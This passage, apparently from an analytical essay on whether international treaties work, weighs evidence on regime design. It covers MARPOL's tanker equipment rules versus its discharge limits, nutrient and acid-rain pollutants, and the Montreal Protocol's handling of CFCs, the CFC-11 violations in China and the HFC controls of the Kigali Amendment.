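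There are two reasons to discount these figures. First, the scores for compliance and problem change include the regime's causal role. A regime that requires only what states were already doing cannot have caused much, so the low score for shallow rules is partly built in. Second, depth may be endogenous. States may write deep rules where substitutes are cheap or producers are few, and the model includes neither feature. Depth could then indicate an easy problem that the malignancy scale misses.

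Compliance was no better with legally binding rules than with other rules (partial correlation 0.05), and regimes with binding rules contributed less to changes in the problem (partial correlation −0.27). Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that states hesitate to make demanding rules binding, but the researchers found only weak evidence that binding rules were less demanding. They could not determine whether it is better to punish violations or to manage them with help and advice.

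The two databases appear to give conflicting results on power. Strong pushers were associated with more behavioural change in Oslo-Seattle but with slightly worse results in the IRD. Differences in coding may explain some of this. Where the two databases had different scores for the same regimes, pushers were in the stronger position in the IRD about 70% of the time, and Breitmeier assigned the IRD's power scores specifically for the 2011 article.

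Breitmeier and colleagues resolve most of the disagreement by making the effect of power depend on the problem. In the IRD, the correlation between pushers' power and compliance was 0.53 where the parties' interests were most incompatible, and −0.14 where they largely agreed. A theory of fit predicts this kind of pattern, in which the same factor helps with one type of problem and not with another. But according to a footnote in the article, the pattern reverses if malignancy is measured by the incentive to disobey instead of by incompatible interests. These two measures are the halves of the IRD's malignancy score, so the best evidence for fit in these data depends on which half one uses.

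Of the factors studied, knowledge has the most consistent association with regime success. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes that improved knowledge of their problem changed behaviour more, with a partial correlation of 0.59, the largest in the article. Breitmeier and colleagues also used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany success or failure. All but one of the combinations that led to high effectiveness included a solid knowledge base. Some combinations rest on only a few cases, and states that already want to act may also fund more research. Still, the result agrees with Young's finding on shared knowledge, which counted against the strong claim.

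The models are much worse at explaining why regimes become less effective. They correctly predicted between 55% and 82% of the increases in effectiveness from one period to the next, depending on the outcome, but predicted none of the declines that coders recorded. Changes like the arrival of stern trawlers in the North Atlantic might explain some declines, but neither database has detailed enough data over time to test this.

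### The review of 224 studies

A much broader review, published in 2022, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Poirier and Hoffman summarise their team's findings in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team collected studies that had measured the effects of treaties quantitatively, rather than asking experts to score regimes. According to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they identified 224 relevant studies from about 24,000 records, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

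The team found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was associated with less child labour.

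Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance may lack good studies, but their title claims more. The 53 treaties are a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 that exist, and they are the ones that researchers found worth measuring and had data for.

The method may favour trade as well. To combine studies of different outcomes, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. Z measures how clearly a study detects an effect, which depends on both the size of the effect and the precision of the estimate. If two studies each find that a treaty raised an outcome by 2%, with standard errors of 1% and 0.5%, their Z-statistics are 2 and 4. Trade studies can use yearly flows between thousands of pairs of countries, which tends to make their standard errors small. Some of the difference between policy areas may therefore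 come from the amount of data available.

Drabek and Iwasaki support the result for economic treaties with a different measure, partial correlations. They combined 1,099 estimates from 41 studies of foreign investment and found positive effects for investment treaties and trade agreements, both bilateral and multilateral.

The review is harder to reconcile with the two databases on environmental treaties. The databases record some change in behaviour in about half of the cases, while the review finds no significant effect overall. Young noticed a similar split before the review appeared. Qualitative case studies, mostly by political scientists, tend to find that regimes matter, while quantitative studies, mostly by economists, tend to raise doubts.

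Both methods have biases that could produce this split. An expert who has spent years on a regime may give it too much credit. Statistical studies often compare a treaty's members with non-members, which works poorly if nearly every state has joined or if the treaty also changes how non-members behave. If a ban on a chemical persuades its main manufacturers to switch products, it will affect customers everywhere, and this comparison could miss most of the effect.

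States also choose which treaties to join, and those that join may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this selection bias is a serious problem, but argues that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Evidence of screening therefore doesn't rule out an effect, though it makes the size of any effect hard to estimate, for trade treaties as much as for others.

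### Trade, enforcement and the strong claim

The success of trade and finance treaties is a problem for the strong claim, because these treaties largely govern conduct. A tariff applies to goods at a border, but a trade treaty limits what a government may charge and whether it may favour one country's goods over another's. The treaty can work without anyone counting or confiscating the goods. If the finding is right, the best-performing group of treaties in the review does not depend on controlling a physical thing.

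A defender of the strong claim could limit it to regimes that restrain a harmful activity, since trade treaties mostly remove restrictions that governments imposed themselves. This narrower claim is consistent with the evidence from trade, but it is less interesting because it no longer explains why regimes in general succeed.

Reciprocity suits trade agreements because tariffs are public, exporters notice when a foreign government breaks its promise, and their own government can retaliate. But trade agreements may also succeed because many governments gain from trade and want the treaty to last, whatever its design. The review cannot separate these explanations because it compares policy areas that differ in both their problems and their instruments.

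Its result on enforcement is somewhat more useful because it concerns a design feature. Outside trade and finance, treaties that provided for sanctions, such as financial penalties or expulsion, did better than those without them. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier says that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

The value of enforcement seems to depend on the type of treaty, roughly as the theory of fit would predict. This is limited evidence for the theory, though, because the five other policy areas contain very different problems, and the theory expects sanctions to suit some and rewards to suit others. An average over all five cannot show where sanctions help. States may also accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to comply with.

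Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them. They suggest that the need for consensus among many countries weakens the text, and Poirier adds that small groups may be more like-minded. If so, small forums may do well partly because their problems are easier.

The effects also appeared earlier than one would expect if they depended on legal force. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signature found the largest effects. According to Hoffman, studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of entry into force found none. He attributes this to socialisation, in which governments absorb new norms while they negotiate. Another possibility is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

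### The missing variable

None of these analyses compares regimes by the kind of thing they control. The published items of the Oslo-Seattle codebook cover whether a regime must set technical standards, but not whether its rules apply to a substance, a ship, a factory or a promise. The 2011 analysis of the IRD has no variable for this either. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan published before the review of 224 studies, divides treaties by policy area, enforcement, type of outcome, number of countries and study design, but not by the kind of thing they control.

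Policy area is a poor proxy for problem-institution fit because environmental treaties alone range from caps on chemicals to broad promises to protect habitats. If the caps worked well and the promises did not, the average effect across environmental treaties could still be indistinguishable from zero.

The choice of cases also limits these studies. A United Nations register lists 272 environmental treaties and related instruments, while the two databases cover 14 and 23 regimes. Several regimes appear in both databases, including those on ozone, whaling, acid rain, endangered species and oil pollution from ships, so where the databases agree, it is partly because they describe the same history. Neither database includes problems on which states never managed to create a regime, which may be the problems that no available instrument fitted.

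Researchers could fill part of the gap with existing data. The IRD often separates components by pollutant or by the target of the rules, so they could record a control point for each of its 92 elements. This would not take very long, but each category would contain few cases. If the elements were spread evenly over seven kinds of control point, there would be about 13 of each, and dividing those evenly into malign and benign problems would leave six or seven per group.

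## Comparisons of two instruments for one pollution problem

If states write two rules for the same problem and one works much better, the problem alone cannot explain the difference. Such pairs are the strongest available test of fit because they remove most of the endogeneity in comparisons across treaties. Bernauer similarly argues in *The effect of international environmental institutions* that an institution's effect is comparatively easy to measure when power and preferences stay constant while the rules change. His example is Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers.

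Good pairs of instruments to compare are rare because states seldom write two full sets of rules for one activity. Comparing two instruments also shows only which of them worked better, and a third might have worked better than both.

### Why tankers dumped oil

A tanker that has delivered its cargo is too light to sail safely, so it takes on sea water as ballast. In good seas it needs ballast equal to about 20% of the weight it can carry, and in rough seas about 50%. Older tankers had separate ballast tanks for only about 10% and carried the rest in empty cargo tanks.

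Some oil still clung to the sides and bottom of those tanks. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts it at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. The oil mixed with the ballast and with the sea water that crews used to wash the other tanks, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before they reached port. Tankers released a million tonnes or more of oil a year in this way, about twice as much as accidents did.

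Dumping was the cheapest way to get rid of the waste. States with large shipping industries had little interest in stopping it, and states that cared about their beaches and seabirds had little power over foreign ships, so the problem was malign in the theory's terms.

### Two rules for the same ships

The main treaty, MARPOL, contains both kinds of rule. One kind limits what a captain may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, the discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the captain may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. The total over a whole ballast voyage may not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. A tanker that carries 100,000 tons may therefore discharge less than 7 tons, compared with the 400 it might once have dumped. Mitchell notes that full compliance with these limits would have eliminated almost all oil pollution from tankers.

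The other set of rules requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water and have their own pipes, so the water never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of sea water. The crude oil dissolves the residue so that the crew can pump it ashore with the cargo. Large tankers from before 1980 must have one or the other, those from 1980 to 1982 must have segregated ballast, and newer ones must have both.

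| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | What the crew does at sea | How the ship is built |
| Where a breach shows | At sea, or in the tanks on arrival at the loading port | In any port, or in the shipyard |
| Penalty | Prosecution, in some cases only by the flag state | Prosecution, or detention of the ship |
| Effect on costs | Careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage | Segregated ballast added $5 million a ship and $1,500 a voyage |
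| Support | Oil and shipping companies generally in favour | Most shipping states against |

Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, among the same countries and over the same period. Based on the bottom two rows, one would expect the opposite, because the discharge limits were cheaper and the oil companies had helped to propose them.

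The make-up of the tanker fleet allows a rough check on half of this finding. According to the National Research Council's *Oil in the Sea III* (2003), ships less than 20 years old made up about 64% of the world's tanker tonnage in 1999, and more than two-thirds of the fleet had segregated ballast or double hulls. If owners had widely evaded the rule, the share with this equipment should have been well below the share of newer ships. It was slightly higher, although some small tankers were exempt and the two-thirds figure may refer to the number of ships rather than tonnage.

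Nobody can check compliance with the discharge limits in this way, because most discharges happen out of sight. The National Research Council had to assume compliance rates, from 90% for the smallest tankers to 99% for the largest. An earlier international study had assumed 80% to 99%. Because these rates were assumed, they can't be used to measure how often captains broke the limits.

### Why the equipment rules worked

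According to Mitchell, the equipment rules made violations easier to see, made penalties credible, cost governments little to enforce and prevented violations instead of merely deterring them.

Violations of discharge limits are harder to detect than violations of equipment standards, especially at sea. To prove that a captain exceeded 60 litres a mile, someone has to find the slick, link it to a ship and estimate how fast the oil came out. The limit on total discharge is easier to check, since a tanker that arrives at a loading port with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its residue. But only officials in oil-exporting countries can make that check, and they may have had little reason to do so if the oil was washing up on other countries' beaches. Inspectors can see a missing ballast tank in every port the ship visits, for as long as it sails.

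Only the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship, could prosecute violations of the 60-litre limit, and many flag states had shipping industries to protect. Under the equipment rules, a port state could detain a ship until it no longer threatened the marine environment. It could do this without the flag state's help, and an idle tanker cost its owner money from the first day.

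Governments could also use inspectors and paperwork that shipping already had. Owners have long relied on classification societies, private bodies that survey ships and certify their condition. According to a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper (2016), every oil tanker there of 150 gross tonnage or more must carry a certificate that its structure and fittings meet MARPOL's requirements, and either the Marine Department or a classification society surveys the ship first. An owner would therefore have needed the cooperation of a shipyard, a surveyor and an insurer to leave out the ballast tanks, while a captain needed only the crew's cooperation to dump oil at night.

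Prevention is probably the most important of the four. According to the Research Council's figures, crude oil tankers without segregated ballast averaged about 23 voyages a year, which gives the crew about 460 opportunities to dump oil over 20 years. But the decision to install segregated ballast tanks comes up only once, in the shipyard, in front of several outside parties.

The Research Council's estimates also show how much less damage a cheating crew can do on a ship with the right tanks. Tankers carry a monitor that measures the oil in anything they pump overboard and is supposed to stop the flow when the oil content is too high. The table gives the estimated discharge from an average crude oil tanker. The bottom row is the Council's fleet totals divided by the number of ships.

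| Crude oil tanker | Monitor working (tonnes a year) | Monitor broken or bypassed (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| With segregated ballast or double hull | 0.08 | 38 |
| Without | About 8 | About 560 |

If every crude tanker with segregated ballast or a double hull had bypassed its monitor in 1999, they would have released about 45,000 tonnes of oil, compared with about 670,000 tonnes from the same number of older ships. These figures are rough because they rest on industry surveys and assumed oil concentrations, but the difference between them is large.

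Equipment does not always have this effect. All ships, not only tankers, collect oily water in their engine rooms. MARPOL requires larger ships to carry separators that clean this water before the crew pumps it out, but the crew can leave the separator off or bypass it with a pipe. Seas At Risk's *The State of Shipping and Oceans* (2023) attributes 90% of the oil that ships discharge to deliberate illegal dumping of residues from routine operations, and reports that prosecutions are rare and penalties negligible. Seas At Risk is a campaign group with an interest in high numbers, and the figure covers more than engine-room waste. But if dumping is anywhere near that common, requiring separators is not enough, because the crew still decides whether to use them. Segregated ballast works because it leaves the crew no such decision to make.

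The equipment rules also worked slowly, because segregated ballast spread mainly as new ships were built. In 1999, about a third of tankers still carried ballast in their cargo tanks. According to the Research Council's figures, those ships would account for more than 90% of the oil tankers discharged even if every ship obeyed the law.

### Oil prices, American power and other explanations

Oil became much more expensive in the 1970s, which gave everyone in the business a reason to waste less of it. That could explain why owners installed crude oil washing, which leaves more oil to sell, but not why they installed segregated ballast, which cost $5 million a ship and brought them no economic benefit. High prices should also have improved compliance with the discharge limits, because captains met them by keeping oil on board.

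Mitchell describes both rules as carrying strong incentives to cheat, even though careful operation saved money. Part of the explanation may be that many tankers belonged to independent owners who carried other companies' oil. These owners had the trouble of keeping the oil, while the cargo's owner got much of the benefit. Mitchell reports that oil companies especially liked the limit on total discharges because it forced independent owners to conserve oil they would otherwise have thrown away.

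The power of the United States is a more serious rival explanation. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes the regime's history as a change of leader. Britain, which led at first, had moderate power, a fairly mild commitment to the environment and little evidence about which rules would work. The United States later took over with far more power, much stronger preferences and more than 15 years of experience with failed policies. Most shipping states accepted segregated ballast largely because they feared an American proposal to require double hulls, which they considered worse. Congress also put the equipment rules into domestic law in 1978, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gave guidance on enforcing them.

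The rules and the state behind them changed at about the same time, so the problem was not held quite as constant as the simplest version of the argument requires. Mitchell has a good reply, which is that the discharge limits stayed in force after the United States took the lead. If American power had been enough, compliance with both sets of rules should have risen together.

Power and design may also have depended on each other. The United States could not follow every tanker across the Atlantic, but it could inspect any tanker that came to unload in Texas. Rules on ship structure, unlike limits on mid-ocean discharges, therefore let a powerful importer use its ports as leverage. This makes the case less encouraging for negotiators who lack a powerful backer, because the better option of regulating ship structure was available for years before anyone with enough influence insisted on it.

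Compliance is only a means to cleaner seas, so the amount of oil discharged also matters. The Research Council estimated that tankers discharged about 36,000 tonnes of cargo oil in 1999, compared with Mitchell's figure of a million or more in earlier decades. But the estimate depends on the assumed compliance rates. If only half of the ships had complied, the same method would give about 300,000 tonnes. Discharges fell greatly under either assumption, but the exact size of the fall is unknown.

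More recent data do not settle the matter. The National Academies' *Oil in the Sea IV* (2022) estimates that the amount of oil entering North American waters from oil transportation fell from about 9,200 tonnes a year in the 1990s to about 800 in the 2010s. Most of that decline is in accidental spills. For routine discharges, the study assumes full compliance because it has no data on violations.

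### Sulphur and ammonia in the acid rain regime

Comparisons between pollutants in one regime reverse the design of the tanker comparison by varying the source of the pollution while the members and the organisation stay the same. These comparisons can show whether point sources are easier to clean up than diffuse ones, but they are weaker evidence about instruments because the rules usually vary with the source.

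The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution dates from 1979. According to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, scientists in Sweden and Norway, two of the countries that suffered most from acid rain, helped bring it about by alerting their governments. Its members dealt with sulphur first. They promised in a 1985 protocol to cut emissions by 30% and agreed on stricter limits in 1994. They did not adopt limits on ammonia until 1999.

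Much of the sulphur came from power stations that burned coal and oil. A government can list its power stations, measure what comes out of each chimney and order the owner to fit a filter or buy cleaner fuel. Ammonia comes mostly from manure and fertiliser on very many farms. It escapes from barns, storage tanks and open fields, in amounts that depend on the weather and how soon the farmer works the manure into the soil.

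As one would expect, sulphur dioxide emissions in the European Union have fallen more than ammonia emissions since 1990, by more than four-fifths compared with less than half.

Three causes other than fit also favoured sulphur reductions, so this evidence for fit is weaker than it looks. Power companies switched from coal to natural gas, often because gas was cheaper. Heavy industry in eastern Europe shrank after 1989. EU law set emission limits for large power stations in 1988, well before it capped national ammonia emissions. Comparing the two pollutants removes only the influences that affected both equally. Switching from coal to gas cuts sulphur but not the ammonia from manure, so its whole effect remains in the difference between the two pollutants.

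Mitchell and colleagues report that most statistical studies that tried to isolate the convention's contribution found its protocols had little effect on emissions. They also point out that the decline in European air pollution may be due to the convention, to EU directives or to both. The statistical studies estimate an average across members, so they could miss a strong effect on a few reluctant states. The effects of the convention and the directives are also hard to separate, since many of the same governments negotiated both and used the same science.

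If the statistical studies are right, the contrast between sulphur and ammonia shows only that large point sources are easier to clean up, whether the pressure comes from a treaty, a directive or the price of gas. The contrast would not then be evidence that the treaty succeeded because its rules fitted point sources.

### Phosphorus and nitrogen in the North Sea

International protection of the North Sea began in 1972, after press reports of toxic waste dumping caused a public outcry. In 1987 the surrounding states took on a less visible problem, nutrient pollution, by agreeing to cut phosphorus and nitrogen inputs to vulnerable areas by about 50% between 1985 and 1995. Both nutrients feed algae, and when large blooms decay, they use up the oxygen that fish need.

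Phosphorus and nitrogen are a closer match than sulphur and ammonia, because they had the same target, deadline and signatories. Most states met or nearly met the phosphorus target, but most fell well short on nitrogen.

Phosphorus came largely from sewage works and factories, and a good part of the phosphorus in sewage came from detergents. Nitrogen came mainly from farmland, where rain washes it out of the soil. But sewage also contains nitrogen, and eroded soil carries phosphorus off fields, so the contrast in results probably understates the difference between pollution from pipes and pollution from fields.

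EU law complicates this comparison less than the one for air pollution. In 1991 the EU adopted one directive on urban sewage and another on nitrates from farms, so binding European rules applied to both nutrients, as did the North Sea target. Governments still did much worse on nitrogen than on phosphorus. That makes it hard to attribute the gap to a lack of legal pressure, though the directives came late in the period and states were slow to carry them out.

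Meeting a target doesn't prove that the target had an effect. Like the coders of the International Regimes Database, Bernauer separates progress from the institution's share in causing it. In his invented example, pollution in the Rhine falls by 25% when the goal was 50%, and international rules account for half of the fall. The rules would then have achieved only a quarter of the intended reduction. For phosphorus, the equivalent calculation would have to subtract the reductions from sewage works that cities would have built anyway to clean up their own rivers and lakes.

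A regime can target an ideal control point and still contribute very little, as the case of chloride in the Rhine shows. The chloride from the Alsatian potash mines came from a known place, and the states along the river had a treaty and money to pay for cuts, so the regime seemed to fit the problem very well. But Bernauer attributes the modest reductions since the late 1980s to the decline of potash mines, coal mines and soda factories along the river rather than to chloride regulation. He also argues that the cost of negotiating who would pay for the cuts offset nearly all of the efficiency gains the scheme was meant to provide.

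Governments may also be unable to tell whether pollution from diffuse sources has fallen, so a regime for runoff would have trouble detecting success, let alone cheating. The National Academies estimate that 1.2 million tonnes of oil, much of it linked to vehicles, run off North American land into the sea each year, compared with 54,000 tonnes in the previous study. They cannot tell whether runoff increased, because the change is within the range of uncertainty and no suitable measurements exist.

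### Choosing the control point

In the tanker case, the same ships carried the same oil on the same routes under both the discharge limits and the ballast tank requirement. Both rules dealt with something physical, so having something physical to control was not enough for success. Success also depended on which physical thing the rule applied to and when. Fit is therefore partly a matter of design, and negotiators who inherit a difficult problem may still be able to find a better place to intervene.

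Detergents show that this can also work for diffuse sources. Millions of households washed phosphate down the drain, but they bought their detergent from fairly few manufacturers, which could replace the phosphate with other ingredients. In the 1980s, several governments restricted phosphate in detergents or persuaded manufacturers to remove it.

Moving the control point is harder for nitrogen. Fertiliser also comes from a limited number of factories, and a government could count or tax it there, but could not ban it, because crops need nitrogen and nothing can replace it. The harm comes from the nitrogen that crops do not absorb, and that amount depends on when and how each farmer spreads the fertiliser. Manure never passes through a factory. Negotiators could move the control point for ballast water and detergent because shipyards and manufacturers had another way to provide the same service,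 but much of the control of nitrogen still has to happen on the farm.

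## Case histories of controls on substances and traded goods

Like the detergent rules on phosphate, the Montreal Protocol regulates a few manufacturers instead of millions of users. By the 1980s people used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam insulation, and to clean circuit boards, but about two dozen chemical companies made nearly all of them. CFCs drift to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Chemists proposed this mechanism in 1974, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and states signed the Protocol in 1987.

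### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Protocol lists chemicals and limits how much of each group a country may produce and consume. Nobody could measure the gas that leaks from every refrigerator, so negotiators defined consumption in a way that requires only factory and customs records. The definition, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, is

consumption = production + imports − exports

Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70, even if all 70 are still in a warehouse. Imports include CFCs in drums but not those inside finished refrigerators, so customs officers don't have to open appliances. Production excludes any amount destroyed by an approved technology. The current text, published by the Ozone Secretariat, also excludes feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory uses up entirely in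 making other chemicals.

A tonne of one chemical can destroy more ozone than a tonne of another, so the treaty weights each by its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11 has a weight of 1, and CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8. A country that uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 of CFC-113 has a weighted total of 140, and if it has to halve that, it can start with whichever chemical is cheaper to give up.

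The formula also penalises trade with non-parties. Under the original text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), exporting countries could not, from 1993, subtract sales to non-parties when calculating their consumption. If the 50 tonnes of exports in the example had gone to non-parties, the country's consumption would have been 120 tonnes instead of 70. Parties also had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and they later restricted trade in products that contain them.

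Without the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties, a country would have gained most by staying out, continuing to make CFCs and benefiting from the ozone layer that others protected. The restrictions made staying out less attractive as each new member joined, because non-parties had fewer places to buy the chemicals or sell their refrigerators. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

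The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries money and more time. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, explain that a developing country qualified for a later schedule if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person. The Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries finance, helps pay for new equipment and training in developing countries. If a country misses a target, the other parties usually respond with assistance and suspend its privileges only in extreme cases. According to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, China joined in 1991 with the London Amendment, which established the Fund, and became both the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals and the Fund's largest beneficiary.

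The 1987 Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century. But parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which does not need ratification. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the rule that an adjustment binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By 2016 the parties had adjusted the treaty six times and amended it five times. Developed countries had to end nearly all CFC use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

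The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's summary of the 2022 scientific assessment.

### When the substitutes appeared

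Substitutes for CFCs arrived at different times for different uses. Manufacturers of spray cans could switch to cheap hydrocarbons in the 1970s, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Substitutes for refrigeration were harder to find. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped most of its research on alternatives around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The main replacement for refrigerators and car air conditioners, the hydrofluorocarbon HFC-134a, reached the market in the early 1990s.

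States therefore agreed to the 50% cut before the key substitute was on sale, and to the complete phase-out when it was available or nearly so. This suggests that substitutes explain the later tightening better than they explain the original treaty. The treaty also helped create the substitutes, since a company will spend more on a replacement if governments have promised to restrict the original. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) describes a split industry in which some firms, including large American ones, already had patents on the next generation of chemicals and stood to gain from a faster transition.

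Methyl bromide was controlled under the same treaty, but its users resisted the substitutes. Farmers used the gas to sterilise soil, and American strawberry growers in particular argued that they could not do without it. Developed countries had to cut their use to 75% of the baseline by 1999, 50% by 2001, 30% by 2003 and zero by 2005. But Lundberg and colleagues report that governments frequently obtained exemptions for agricultural uses after the phase-out date. The members, the Fund and the trade measures were the same as for CFCs, but the growers' lobby was unusually strong, so the delay may be due as much to political influence as to chemistry.

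Substitutes do not keep a banned chemical off the market if they cost more. In the 2010s, some manufacturers in China went back to using CFC-11, more than twenty years after others had learned to work without it.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked some, but the total in the atmosphere should have fallen faster each year. Instead, the decline slowed from 0.8% a year in 2002–2012 to 0.5% in 2014–2018 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*). The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which suggested a source in the north.

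Scientists can turn a slower decline into an estimate of emissions because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. In any year,

E = ΔB + B / L

where E is emissions, B is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔB is its change over the year and L is the gas's average lifetime, about 52 years. Take 5.5 million tonnes as a round figure for B. About 106,000 tonnes then break down each year. If the total falls by 0.8%, or 44,000 tonnes, people must have released about 62,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 0.5%, they must have released about 78,000. The researchers who announced the discovery in 2018 used far more careful models and put the increase at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

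This calculation shows that someone is cheating but does not identify the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined wind models with frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of the Chinese coast. They traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because few other regions have stations close enough.

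The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile investigated in China and bought samples for testing. More than 85% of the foam companies it surveyed confirmed that they used CFC-11. According to Yang, EIA explained that stricter building standards had increased demand for insulating foam just as the phase-out of HCFC-141b, the legal blowing agent, pushed up that chemical's price. EIA added that most foam companies were small or medium-sized, which made violations hard to find.

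China's delegates first condemned EIA's report as baseless, though China had already begun to investigate. Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in the products of ten, and uncovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. That is less than half a percent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. China acknowledged at that year's meeting of the parties that its monitoring was extremely weak. In a second campaign in 2019, officers carried portable detectors. The officers found that one company, Minghe, had illegally bought and used 849.5 tons of CFC-11, according to Cooling Post, a trade publication. The case led to the first prison sentence in China for such an offence.

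Global emissions fell quickly after the exposure, dropping by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019 to their 2008–2012 level. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about 60% of that fall to eastern China. They estimate that unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 totaled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. The range is wide because nobody knows how much gas remains in old foam or how fast it escapes. They expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic.

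The regime detected a serious violation that then mostly stopped, a better outcome than most regimes can show. But it took about five years for scientists to publish the evidence, which came from research networks and a campaign group because the treaty has no inspectors of its own. The episode also complicates the idea that CFCs have few producers. Few companies made them legally, but the number of people who could make them matters more after a ban, because the process is well known and a small clandestine plant can supply many foam makers.

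The episode is also some of the best evidence that the rules matter. If better technology alone had ended the use of CFCs, nobody would have gone back to them when the price of the alternative rose.

### The Kigali Amendment as a test of fit

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, which is why industry adopted them as replacements. But they are very strong greenhouse gases. HFC-134a causes about 1,300 times as much warming as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. In 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year. The ozone regime had contributed to this growth. Lundberg and colleagues find that countries' use of HFCs rose as their limits on the previous generation of chemicals tightened.

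That year the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The Kigali Amendment uses the same formula for consumption but weights each gas by its warming effect instead of its effect on ozone. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) and an earlier draft of the same briefing note give these schedules, as cuts from each country's baseline:

| Countries | Freeze | First cuts | Final step |
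|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | None | 10% by 2019, 40% by 2024 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | From 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia | 2028 | From 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

Without the amendment, emissions of HFCs would have nearly tripled by 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 4.26 billion. The Secretariat projects that the schedule will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes by 2050 and avoid 0.1°C of warming by then and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The 2022 scientific assessment gives a range of 0.3–0.5°C for 2100, excluding HFC-23, a by-product.

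Controlling HFCs is close to a natural test of fit, because HFCs cause the same kind of harm as carbon dioxide but come from the same kind of industry as CFCs. If climate agreements do badly because the harm is global, delayed and unevenly spread, an HFC agreement should do badly too, but if they do badly because the sources are hard to control, it should do about as well as the ozone treaty.

So far the results look more like those of the ozone treaty. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). All but one of the developed countries have met their first targets, and nearly all the developing countries with a 2024 freeze have kept to it. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

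One year of decline is not much evidence, and the freeze was an easy target. Most developing countries' baselines include an allowance for the older chemicals that HFCs were replacing, so their limits started well above what many of them used. The European Union cut its HFC use by more than 40% between 2015 and 2023, but it started cutting before the Kigali Amendment existed, so the amendment can explain only part of the reduction.

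Funding is a weak point. An expert panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica reported in November 2026. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Secretariat describes this as adequate, though it is 41% to 57% of the estimate. The United States used to provide about a quarter of the Fund's revenue, but Congress has halted those payments. American regulators were also expected to delay some domestic HFC rules. The United States has not withdrawn from the amendment, and much of its cooling industry still supports it, partly because companies fear losing access to foreign markets.

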